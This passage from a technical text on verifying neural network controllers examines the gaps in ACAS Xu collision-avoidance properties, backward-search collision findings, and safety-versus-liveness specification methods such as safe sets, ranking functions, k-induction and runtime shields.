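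The 2026 competition showed that verifiers are now far faster. Ladner and colleagues explain that its aircraft benchmark has 186 queries instead of 171 because it applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. Katz and colleagues had left some networks out. For example, they did not test properties 3 and 4 on the three networks for a previous advisory of COC and a τ of 60 seconds or more.

The English descriptions of the properties are much looser than the formal conditions. The appendix to *Reluplex* gives these bounds for three of them:

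| Property | Precondition P | Postcondition Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC does not have the highest score |
| 3 | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC does not have the lowest score |
| 6 | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; θ ≥ 0.7 or θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 | COC has the lowest score |

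The preconditions of properties 2 and 3 are each a single box, while property 6 needs two, one for intruders on the left and one for intruders on the right.

### What "never the highest score" forbids

The networks imitate a table of costs, so the advisory with the *lowest* score wins. Property 2 requires only that COC is never the worst of the five options. It doesn't require the network to choose COC, as these made-up scores show:

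| COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Advisory | Property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | COC | satisfied |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | weak left | satisfied |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | weak left | violated |

The second and third rows lead to the same turn, but only the third breaks the property. A violation means the network advises a needless turn, because COC can't have both the highest and the lowest score unless all five scores are equal. But proving that the property holds doesn't rule out needless turns. The one network that satisfies property 2 could in principle advise a turn on every input in P. Property 1 has the same weakness. A score of 1400 for COC is below the threshold of 1500, but the network still wouldn't advise COC if another advisory scored 1300.

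The direction of property 2 is easy to get wrong. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), which estimates how likely a network is to break a property, describes property 2 as a ban on COC as the best action and counts an output as unsafe when COC has the lowest score. In that version, a network fails if it lets the ownship stay on course when a slow intruder is more than ten miles away, even though staying on course is the right action in that situation.

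### Two failures with different remedies

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues decided this was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so even though the intruder is far away. The researchers had not taken this into account when they wrote the property, and they gave up the requirement rather than change the policy.

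Property 8 concerns a network with a τ of 100 seconds and a previous advisory of weak left, and it allows the network to advise only COC or weak left again. The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining the network.

A verifier can show that the policy and the specification disagree, but people have to decide which is wrong. For property 8, the table helped because it was a separate record of what the network was supposed to do.

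### Correct advice that comes too late

A network can satisfy property 3 and still not prevent a head-on collision. The property covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Aviation authorities define a *near mid-air collision* as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the aircraft in property 3 are at the same altitude, they will have a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises.

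Property 5 applies even later. Its precondition requires the intruder to be 250 to 400 feet away, and the property concerns the network for τ = 0, when the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. Bak and Tran count every such state as a collision.

Even an ideal policy might not satisfy properties of this kind. Katz, Moss and colleagues show a simplified example in which the best policy gives no advisory when a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, because alerts are penalised and an alert would not help. A requirement to alert whenever a collision is imminent would therefore rule out the best policy.

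Property 3 also leaves out half of the headings it seems to cover. Intruders with ψ = 3.12 and ψ = −3.12 are both flying almost directly at the ownship, because π and −π are the same direction, but the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 includes only the first.

Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the aircraft avoid each other. They suggested checking this by combining their tool with an analysis of the aircraft's motion. That analysis is necessary because individually correct decisions don't guarantee a safe flight.

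### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran modelled the networks and the aircraft as a closed loop. Their assumptions all favour the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line.

The networks give a new advisory every second. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the limit of the system's range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart and τ is zero. In a *level* encounter, both aircraft stay at the same altitude and τ is always zero. In a *non-level* encounter, τ counts down by one each second.

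A forward search starts from a set of initial states and calculates where the aircraft could go. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) applies this approach to an ACAS Xu controller. Bak and Tran note that researchers had managed such forward analyses only for small sets of initial states, so they searched in the opposite direction:

1. Divide the unsafe states into small cells. Only the relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east.
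2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on these earlier states and keep only those in which a network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can end in this cell. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

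Step 3 needs the networks' advice for whole regions of states. Bak and Tran avoided using a verifier for this by rounding the state to a grid (*quantisation*) before passing it to the network. The network then gives the same advice everywhere in a grid cell, so one run per cell is enough.

Quantisation changes the policy slightly, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision without the rounding. They halved one of the grid widths and searched again if the aircraft missed each other in the replay. Collisions that also occur in the replay are real collisions under the original networks, within this model of flight. A proof of safety provides no collision to replay, so it covers only the quantised system.

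### A turn into the intruder's path

For the first search, Bak and Tran used a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened in the original system.

In the most worrying case, the intruder approaches the ownship from behind and to its left, flying in roughly the same direction. They start 61,462 feet apart, with the ownship flying at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. But when they are 54,540 feet apart, the system advises a weak right turn. It continues to advise right turns for almost a minute, steering the ownship back into the intruder's path. The last recorded distance between them is 254 feet.

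Property 6, "If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC", which Katz and colleagues had proved for this network, doesn't cover the first of these turns, although its English wording seems to. The distance, the direction of the intruder and both speeds meet the property's precondition, but the precondition also requires the intruder's heading to be within 0.005 radians of directly opposite the ownship's. That range is less than a thousandth of all possible headings, and this intruder's heading is outside it. The proof is correct, but it covers far fewer situations than the English sentence describes.

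Other collisions have different causes. In one, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, which would probably mean retraining the networks. In another, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second, and the aircraft collide after more than two and a half minutes. Shortly before the collision, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, so θ jumps from −π to π even though the real direction hardly changes. The network's advice then switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

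### Where the search found no collision

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried excluding slow ownships. They proved the quantised system safe when the ownship's speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The permitted speeds are around the speed of sound, so the result offers little reassurance for ordinary drones.

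The quantised system was no longer safe at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. After refining the grid, Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system with the ownship flying at 964.1 feet per second. The encounter was non-level, with an initial τ of 75 seconds. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when τ reached zero, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot collision threshold.

They also proved the quantised system safe for one pair of fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The proof took 61 seconds, while an earlier study of a simpler system at the same speeds needed 227 hours of processor time.

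Both proofs check the distance only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, between two checks. Since the proofs cover all starting positions, they would probably catch most such cases from a slightly different start, but this isn't guaranteed. Bak and Tran write that a more cautious version of the method could cover the time between checks.

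### Why simulations missed most of this

Developers had originally tested the compressed system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran the same number under their own ideal conditions and repeated this 100 times for each type of encounter:

| | Level encounters | Non-level encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any unsafe run (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
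| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

For non-level encounters, a batch of 1.5 million simulations would therefore usually find no collision. In the unsafe level encounters, the ownship's average speed was 133.4 feet per second and the intruder's was 997.8. (The paper's text swaps the two aircraft.) Bak and Tran drew the starting states evenly from the whole permitted range, so the rates don't measure how often collisions would happen in real traffic, where some combinations of speeds are much rarer than others.

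A collision avoidance system can be useful even if a small number of collisions still occur. Its safety is usually measured by the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If 1,000 out of a million encounters would end in a near mid-air collision without the system, and the system prevents 900 of these but causes 20 others, 120 remain and the risk ratio is 0.12. This is a large improvement, but the ratio doesn't show that the system caused 20 of the remaining cases. The chase from behind is an example of a case the system causes. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS has a similar risk ratio, reducing the risk of collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it.

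They also estimate that less than one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision. The "collisions" in Bak and Tran's results are all near mid-air collisions.

### Prototype networks and the real system

ACAS X uses the table, and Katz, Moss and colleagues describe compressing it with neural networks as research, so none of these results is about a system in service. Bak and Tran didn't run the table on the same encounters, so it is unclear whether the collisions come from compression errors or from the table itself.

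The 45 networks are still used as a benchmark. The 2026 competition and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* test them, but only on single decisions.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead try to remove the compression errors. They work with HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. They run the network on every point of the table's grid and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none. In the best designs, the network alone is right on at least 97% of the grid, and the system with corrections matches the table on all of it. For HCAS, the network and corrections together are almost a thousand times smaller than the table.

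This guarantee covers the grid points but not the states between them. It also ensures only agreement with the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision in some encounter, a perfect copy of the table will too.

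## From single decisions to whole trajectories

Each verified property of the ACAS Xu networks concerned a single advisory, but the collisions developed over many advisories. Preferences such as "never collide" and "reach the target" are about whole trajectories. A designer can turn many preferences about what must *never* happen into conditions on single actions, if a model of the environment shows what each action may lead to. Conditions on single actions can also guarantee that something *eventually* happens, but they usually rule out some policies that would also have succeeded.

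### "Never" and "eventually"

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define both ideas exactly. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state for ever) and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. Call a finite beginning of a run *irreparable* if no continuation of it satisfies the property. Then:

- In a *safety property*, every run that violates the property has an irreparable beginning. "Never collide" is a safety property because a run that violates it contains a first collision, and nothing that happens later can undo it.
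- In a *liveness property*, no finite beginning is irreparable. "Eventually reach the target" is a liveness property because a robot that has wandered about for a million steps might still reach the target on the next one.

"Reach the target within 100 steps" is a safety property, although it sounds like a demand for progress, because no continuation can repair a run that has missed the deadline. The definition of liveness does not depend on what the system can physically do. A robot stuck at the bottom of a stairwell has not yet violated "eventually reach the target", because some sequence of states leads from there to the target, even if no robot could follow it.

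"Reach the target without colliding" combines a safety property with a liveness property and is itself neither. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part consists of all runs without an irreparable beginning. The liveness part consists of all runs that satisfy the property, plus all runs that have an irreparable beginning. A run in both parts has no irreparable beginning, so it must satisfy the property. For example, total correctness of a program splits into partial correctness, a safety property, and termination, a liveness property.

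The safety and liveness parts need different proofs. The usual way to prove safety is to find an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The usual way to prove liveness is to find a quantity that decreases with every step and can't decrease forever.

### Staying in the safe set

Suppose a model of the environment lists, for each state and action, every next state that could follow. The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy can avoid every unsafe state forever, whichever of the possible next states occur. A car doing 100 km/h one metre from a wall hasn't crashed, but it is already outside the safe set.

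Now consider this specification for a policy f that observes the full state s:

- P(s): s is in the safe set.
- Q(s, f(s)): every state that could follow when f takes the action f(s) in s is also in the safe set.

If the designer judges policies from every state in the safe set, this specification captures "never reach an unsafe state" exactly.

*Every policy that satisfies it is safe.* A run that starts in the safe set is still there after one step, therefore after two, and so on. The safe set contains no unsafe states, so the run never reaches one.

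*Every safe policy satisfies it.* Suppose f breaks the specification. Then in some state s of the safe set, f takes an action that could lead to a state t outside it. No policy is guaranteed to avoid unsafe states from t, so f could reach one from s. Since s is one of the states from which the designer judges f, f is not safe.

The specification can also always be satisfied. If a policy g is safe from s, it is still safe from every state that its action in s could lead to. Those states are therefore in the safe set, so g's action in s satisfies Q.

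Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, reach the same conclusion by treating the controller and its environment as two players in a game on a finite graph. A strategy in their sense may permit several moves in the same position. It is the most permissive winning strategy if it allows every behaviour that any other winning strategy allows. In a game where the controller only has to avoid forbidden positions, they find this strategy as follows:

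1. Start with the set of all positions that are not forbidden.
2. Remove a position if it is the controller's turn and every move leads out of the set, or if it is the environment's turn and some move leads out.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The remaining positions are the safe set, and the most permissive strategy allows any move that stays inside it. The controller needs no memory of earlier moves. Bernet and colleagues also prove a converse, that any game with a most permissive winning strategy is essentially a game of avoidance, and the strategy is again to stay in the winning set. As in the argument above, a strategy counts as winning in their result only if it wins from every position where winning is possible.

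### Judging from one starting state

The argument fails if the designer cares only about runs from one particular state. Suppose a robot always starts at a fork, and both corridors lead to a staircase where it has to stop:

| Policy | At the fork | At the left stairs | At the right stairs | Safe from the fork? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | LEFT | STOP | FORWARD | yes |
| h | RIGHT | FORWARD | STOP | yes |
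| f at the fork, h elsewhere | LEFT | FORWARD | STOP | no |

The policy f would fall down the right-hand stairs, but it is acceptable because it never reaches them from the fork. Combining two acceptable policies has produced an unacceptable one, so no input-output specification captures "never fall, starting from the fork" exactly. The second half of the argument fails here because driving forward at the right-hand stairs leads out of the safe set but no longer makes f unacceptable.

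The designer can still require the robot to stop at both staircases. This guarantees safety but rejects f and h. It is often worthwhile, since someone may pick up the robot and put it down in the other corridor. Alternatively, the designer can prove f safe with a smaller invariant containing only the fork and the left-hand corridor. Every policy that is safe from the fork has an invariant of this kind, namely the set of states it can reach. But the invariant for f does not work for h, so each policy needs its own specification.

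### When to brake

The right numbers for a simple rule also depend on the safe set. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Every 0.5 seconds, its policy chooses either BRAKE, which decelerates the car at 5 m/s², or DRIVE, which accelerates it at up to 2 m/s². Stopping from a speed v takes v²/(2 · 5) metres, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. The car is in the safe set when the obstacle is at least this far away.

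"Brake if the obstacle is within the stopping distance of 10 metres" seems to follow, but it permits a crash. If the obstacle is 10.5 metres away, the rule allows DRIVE. By the next decision:

- The car's speed is up to 10 + 2 · 0.5 = 11 m/s.
- It has covered up to 10 · 0.5 + ½ · 2 · 0.5² = 5.25 metres, so 5.25 metres remain.
- Stopping from 11 m/s takes 11²/10 = 12.1 metres.

The car will hit the obstacle at about 8.3 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can from then on. The rule checks only that the car is in the safe set now, while Q requires it to be there at the next decision as well. DRIVE is acceptable only if at least 12.1 metres will remain after the step:

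d − 5.25 ≥ 12.1, so d ≥ 17.35.

The car therefore has to brake whenever the obstacle is less than 17.35 metres away. The same calculation for any speed v gives

d < 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/10 = 0.1v² + 0.7v + 0.35.

(If the obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance, a crash is unavoidable and the exact specification allows any action, but few designers would object to requiring the car to brake there too.)

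This boundary is curved, so a verifier that accepts only linear inequalities needs an approximation. For speeds up to 10 m/s, the designer could require braking whenever d < 1.7v + 0.35, using a straight line that joins the two ends of the curve. At 5 m/s, the car would have to brake from 8.85 metres instead of 6.35. Using two lines that meet on the curve at 5 m/s reduces the largest extra distance from 2.5 metres to about 0.6.

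### Why "eventually" does not reduce

Suppose a robot moves around a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5 clockwise, and has to reach cell 0. From each other cell, it can move clockwise or anticlockwise. A policy of always moving clockwise gets the robot to the goal from any cell, and so does a policy of always moving anticlockwise. But if the policy is to move clockwise from cell 2 and anticlockwise from cell 3, a robot that reaches either cell moves back and forth between them forever.

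An input-output specification that accepts the first two policies must allow both directions in every cell, so it accepts the third too. Judging policies from every state doesn't help this time, because the two good policies succeed from every cell.

Of the 32 possible policies, six always reach the goal. Each of these moves the robot anticlockwise in the cells up to some point and clockwise in all the cells after it. Any other policy has two neighbouring cells that send the robot back and forth between them.

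Bernet and colleagues' result explains why this is a general problem. A robot with a memory could go from cell 2 to cell 3 and back once, ten times or a thousand times before heading for the goal. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all these detours. It would then also allow the robot to go back and forth for ever, because after any number of detours, an endless run looks the same as one that will later head for the goal.

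### A measure that must fall

A designer can use a single-step condition to guarantee that the robot eventually reaches the goal. The designer chooses a *measure*, a function that gives every state a non-negative whole number, and requires every action to lower it until the robot gets there. A measure that starts at 5 can fall at most five times, so the robot must arrive within five actions. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes this as a common pattern in two fields. Computer scientists use *ranking functions* to prove that programs terminate, and control engineers use *Lyapunov functions*, which are like stored energy running down, to prove that a system settles at an equilibrium. If the measure can take fractional values, the designer should require it to fall by at least a fixed amount each time, because a sequence such as 1, ½,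 ¼ can keep falling without ever reaching zero.

On the ring, the choice of measure determines which policies pass:

| Measure | Values in cells 1 to 5 | Accepted policies |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance to the goal | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2 of the 6 good ones |
| Clockwise distance to the goal | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2 of the 6: always clockwise, and clockwise except in cell 1 |
| Anticlockwise distance to the goal | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 of the 6: always anticlockwise, and anticlockwise except in cell 5 |

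Shortest distance, which seems the natural measure, rejects both of the policies that never change direction. No measure accepts more than two of the six policies. A policy has a choice only in a cell whose value is higher than both of its neighbours', and there can be only one such cell, because two would have a low point between them from which no action lowers the measure. As with invariants, the designer can find a measure for each good policy, such as the number of steps that policy takes to reach the goal from each cell, but not one that accepts them all.

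Adding a deadline lets the designer accept more behaviour. All six good policies reach the goal within five steps, so the designer could add a countdown from 5 to the state and require that the goal always stay reachable before the countdown ends. This turns the liveness property into a safety property. Bernet and colleagues use counters in the same way to build a strategy that allows every run of every memoryless winning strategy.

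The countdown works well for monitoring a run, but it is still too strict for checking a policy in every state. In cell 1 with one step left, the robot has to go anticlockwise. A verifier would therefore reject the always-clockwise policy, although that policy never reaches this state if it starts with the full five steps.

### A steel-rolling controller that stopped making progress

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi et al., 2026) describes a controller that was proved safe but did not finish its task. The task is to roll a hot steel slab down to a target thickness. Before each pass through the rollers, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. A run ends when the slab reaches the target or after 25 passes.

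The controllers are short Python programs that a language model wrote and improved using feedback from a simulator. The researchers collected 174 of them and proved three safety conditions for every one:

- The controller never makes the slab thinner than the target.
- It never exceeds the machine's limit for one pass.
- It never asks for a negative reduction.

A controller that always asked for a reduction of zero would satisfy all three.

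The best controller scored 55.5 on the scenarios used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. But it failed to finish five of the 42 scenarios that Siboni and colleagues tried outside that range. In one case, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm and got as far as 5.400015 mm. A finishing rule makes the whole remaining reduction in one pass if that is within the machine's limit. The limit was 3.4 mm and 3.400015 mm remained, so the rule didn't apply. Another rule set a reduction of about 0.5 mm. The simulator treats any reduction below 1 mm as an idle pass, so the slab stayed the same and the controller repeated that setting until the run ended.

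The researchers had written 11 specifications, covering matters such as safety and consistency, but none required progress. They point out that one more line would have exposed the problem by requiring the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the machine allows a 1 mm pass. This condition applies to a single step and uses a measure that falls, the remaining thickness.

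The extra condition would catch this failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller finishes. A controller that removes exactly 1 mm per pass satisfies it, yet 25 passes take only 25 mm off a slab that has to lose 98 mm. To prove that a run finishes in time, the designer would have to relate the required reduction to the number of passes left. The condition also rejects a controller that idles for one pass and completes the job in the next, but this matters little here because the task's score includes a penalty for every pass.

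### Working back from a proof about the whole system

Choosing the conditions first and hoping that they add up to safe behaviour is risky. A designer can instead start with the preference about the whole system and work out what the proof requires of the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the physical world. To prove a property Φ of the whole, they look for a specification ψ of the network and prove two claims separately:

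ψ(N), and for every function f: if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))).

A neural network verifier proves the first claim. The second doesn't mention the trained network, so a person can prove it using an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Daggitt and colleagues connect the two proofs with Vehicle, a language that translates one specification for both kinds of tool.

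In their main example, a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading m₁ and the previous reading m₀, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The specification is:

- P: both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.
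- Q: |c + 2m₁ − m₀| < 1.25.

It is hard to see why anyone would want this from a steering controller, but a short calculation explains it. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the car's previous, current and next positions. The last movement, p₁ − p₀, was the sum of the car's velocity and the wind. The next movement is the same, except that the network changes the velocity by c and the wind changes by some amount g:

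p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + c + g.

By the postcondition, c equals m₀ − 2m₁ plus a remainder r smaller than 1.25. Each reading is the true position plus an error, so m₀ = p₀ + e₀ and m₁ = p₁ + e₁. Substituting these makes both old positions cancel:

p₂ = e₀ − 2e₁ + r + g.

The right-hand side is smaller than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre line. The next reading is then within 3.25, which satisfies the precondition for the next decision, and the argument repeats for ever. (If the car starts at rest on the centre line without wind, its first step takes it at most 1 unit away.)

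The figure of 1.25 in the calculation is what remains for the network after changes in the wind use up 1 of the 3 available units and sensor errors use up 0.75. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.5, only 0.5 would remain. The network doesn't need to observe the wind or its own velocity, because two successive readings contain enough information about the sum of wind and velocity.

The specification is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that breaks it may still keep the car on the road. The model is also simplified because it moves the car in discrete steps. In a second example, Daggitt and colleagues proved in continuous time that a medical device with a neural controller is safe.

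Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) had already divided the work this way in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They proved the claim about the physical system in a logic for systems that mix continuous motion with separate control decisions, and used a specialised verifier for the network. Daggitt and colleagues say this is the only earlier attempt they know of, and note that Teuber and colleagues combined the two proofs by hand. A mistake in copying a condition from one tool to the other would therefore go unnoticed.

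### Checking several steps at once

When no suitable single-step condition is known, a verifier can examine several decisions together. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, combine k copies of the network into one large network. The first copy receives a permitted starting input, and constraints ensure that each later input could follow from the previous input and the action taken there. The verifier then searches for a sequence that contains a bad state.

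This method, called *bounded model checking*, finds violations that take several steps to develop. But if the verifier finds none, it has ruled them out only for the first k steps. For a network with n neurons, the number of cases it must check in the worst case also grows from about 2ⁿ for a single decision to about 2ᵏⁿ for k steps.

The 2021 study by Amir and colleagues uses *k-induction* to prove properties for runs of any length. For a liveness property, the verifier looks for a sequence of k consecutive states, starting from any state, that contains no good state. If no such sequence exists, every run must reach a good state at least once in every k steps.

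The researchers applied this to Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Aurora receives three statistics for each of its last ten decisions and has a single hidden layer of 48 neurons. They proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions remain excellent, and eventually lowers it if they remain poor. The first proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds, while the second needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

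Both proofs establish a deadline, which is stronger than showing that the desired behaviour eventually happens. With k = 2, Aurora can't make two decisions in a row under excellent conditions without raising the rate. This deadline is a safety property. The method can't prove liveness for a policy that always succeeds eventually but has no upper limit on the delay.

Bounded model checking can also look for a loop, a sequence that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one. It cannot find such a loop in the steel controller, whose input includes the number of passes so far, so no state ever repeats exactly. Eliyahu and colleagues discuss this difficulty and suggest searching instead for a long sequence without a good state.

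### Writing the preference in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* describes whole runs with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". A designer can use it to write "always not COLLIDE" or "not COLLIDE until TARGET". The second formula also requires the robot to reach the target eventually. It expresses the preference on the ring exactly, and the designer doesn't have to choose a measure or a direction.

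Such formulas can also describe tasks with several stages, for example "pick up the parcel in room A, then take it to room B". A robot in the corridor between the rooms should head for A before it has the parcel and for B afterwards, so its position alone doesn't determine the right action. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the usual solution is to add indicators of completed stages to the state. Most methods build these automatically by translating the formula into a small machine that follows the run and changes its own state whenever a stage is complete.

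A formula makes the preference precise, but someone still has to train a policy to satisfy it and check the result. Jothimurugan notes that training methods guarantee convergence to the best policy only if they are given some information about the environment in advance, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability. Without such information, an agent can't tell a safe action from one that leads to disaster once in a billion attempts. Verification of the closed loop works only over short horizons, because approximation errors build up from step to step. Jothimurugan therefore divides a long task into short ones, such as a racetrack into individual turns, and trains and verifies a controller for each.

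### Replacing unsafe actions at run time

A *shield* is a separate program that checks every action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break the specification, so the policy itself can remain imperfect. If there is an obstacle on the left and the policy chooses LEFT, the shield might choose RIGHT instead.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why this is attractive. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. None of these agents collided in 100 random trials, yet for every one of them a verifier found inputs that would cause a collision. In a further test on one task, the five agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one. The shield replaced 5% to 11% of their actions.

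With the shield, decisions took 31 to 40 times as long because it had to check every action, including the great majority that were already safe. Corsi and colleagues therefore use a verifier beforehand to find regions of inputs where the policy always acts correctly, and switch the shield on only outside those regions.

A shield has to block every action that leads out of the safe set, even if the collision would come later than the next step. In the braking example, a shield that blocks DRIVE only when it would cause a collision within the next 0.5 seconds would allow DRIVE at 10.5 metres, and by the next decision there would be no safe action left to substitute.

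Shields are also much better suited to safety than to liveness. By definition, a liveness requirement such as "eventually reach the target" can still be met after any finite run, so no single action violates it and could be blocked by a shield. For example, a shield against collisions will let a robot stand still for ever. To enforce progress, the designer has to add a deadline or a measure that must decrease over time.

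### What each method needs from a model of the environment

All of these methods depend on knowing how the environment responds to the agent, but they need this knowledge in different forms:

| Method | What the model must provide |
|---|---|
| Staying in the safe set | every possible next state for each state and action, in a form that allows someone to compute the set |
| Falling measure | the same, to show that every possible next state has a lower value |
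| Specification from a system proof | equations of motion and limits on disturbances and sensor errors |
| Checking several steps | constraints linking each input to the next, usually linear or piecewise linear |
| Temporal logic | nothing to write the formula, a simulator or the real system to train, a full model to prove |
| Shield | the effects of each action, and the current state during every run |

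The model doesn't always have to be detailed. For Aurora, consecutive inputs share nine of their ten entries, because each new set of statistics pushes out the oldest. To model the Internet, the proofs need only this overlap and the assumption that conditions stay excellent or poor.

Eliyahu and colleagues also recommend making the model too permissive when the exact behaviour is hard to describe, so that it includes some transitions that can't really happen. A proof remains valid because it still covers everything the environment can do, but some counterexamples may be spurious. If the car in the braking example can in fact accelerate by only 1 m/s², the true threshold is 16.15 metres, and a verifier using the original model will report a counterexample for a policy that drives on at 17 metres even though the car could still stop. A model that leaves out something the environment can do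 is more dangerous, because the proof may then succeed for a policy that crashes.

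## Conditions on images, histories and conversations

The preconditions so far either concerned quantities that the policy receives as numbers, such as a distance, or assumed that the policy observes the full state. But many preferences depend on information that the input doesn't provide directly. For example, a car's camera provides pixels rather than the distance to a pedestrian, and a language model that makes payments receives a conversation rather than a record of what the user has approved.

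### When two states produce the same observation

Let W(s) be the set of actions that the designer accepts in state s. A specification over observations gives each observation x a single set of allowed actions. If two states s and t both produce x, this set has to work for both, so it can safely contain only actions that are in W(s) and also in W(t). This leads to a basic limit:

**If two states produce the same observation and no action is acceptable in both, no satisfiable specification over observations is correct for both.**

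If a specification allows at least one action at x, it allows one that is wrong in s or in t, and if it allows none, it rejects every policy.

The Turtlebot's distance sensors point in directions 30 degrees apart. At a distance of 20 centimetres, neighbouring beams are about 10 centimetres apart, so a table leg 3 centimetres thick can stand between them. Compare two states:

- The floor is empty and the target is straight ahead. The designer wants FORWARD.
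- Everything is the same, except that a table leg stands between two beams, so close that a step forward would hit it. The designer wants LEFT or RIGHT.

Both states produce the same nine numbers. A designer who cares only about collisions could forbid FORWARD on this observation. But an empty floor produces the same observation, so the robot would have to turn on the spot even when its way to the target was clear. If the designer also requires progress, no action is allowed.

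Three or more states can conflict even if every pair of them is compatible. Suppose three states produce the same observation, and the designer accepts FORWARD or LEFT in the first, LEFT or RIGHT in the second, and FORWARD or RIGHT in the third. Any two of these states share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable in all three.

Rewriting the formula can't solve this problem, but spacing the beams 5 degrees apart would leave gaps of less than 2 centimetres at the same distance. The designer could also assume that every obstacle is wide enough to cross a beam, but then the proof applies only in rooms where this is true. Or the designer could give the policy a memory, because an earlier reading may have picked up the table leg from a different angle.

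### No formula for a pedestrian

A camera image usually contains the information a condition depends on, but nobody knows how to write the condition in terms of pixels. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers. "A pedestrian is ahead" describes some set of these images, but pedestrians vary in position, size, clothing and lighting, and no known list of inequalities on pixels captures them all. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes this argument about stop signs, and adds that if such a formula existed, a programmer could use it as a detector and machine learning would be unnecessary.

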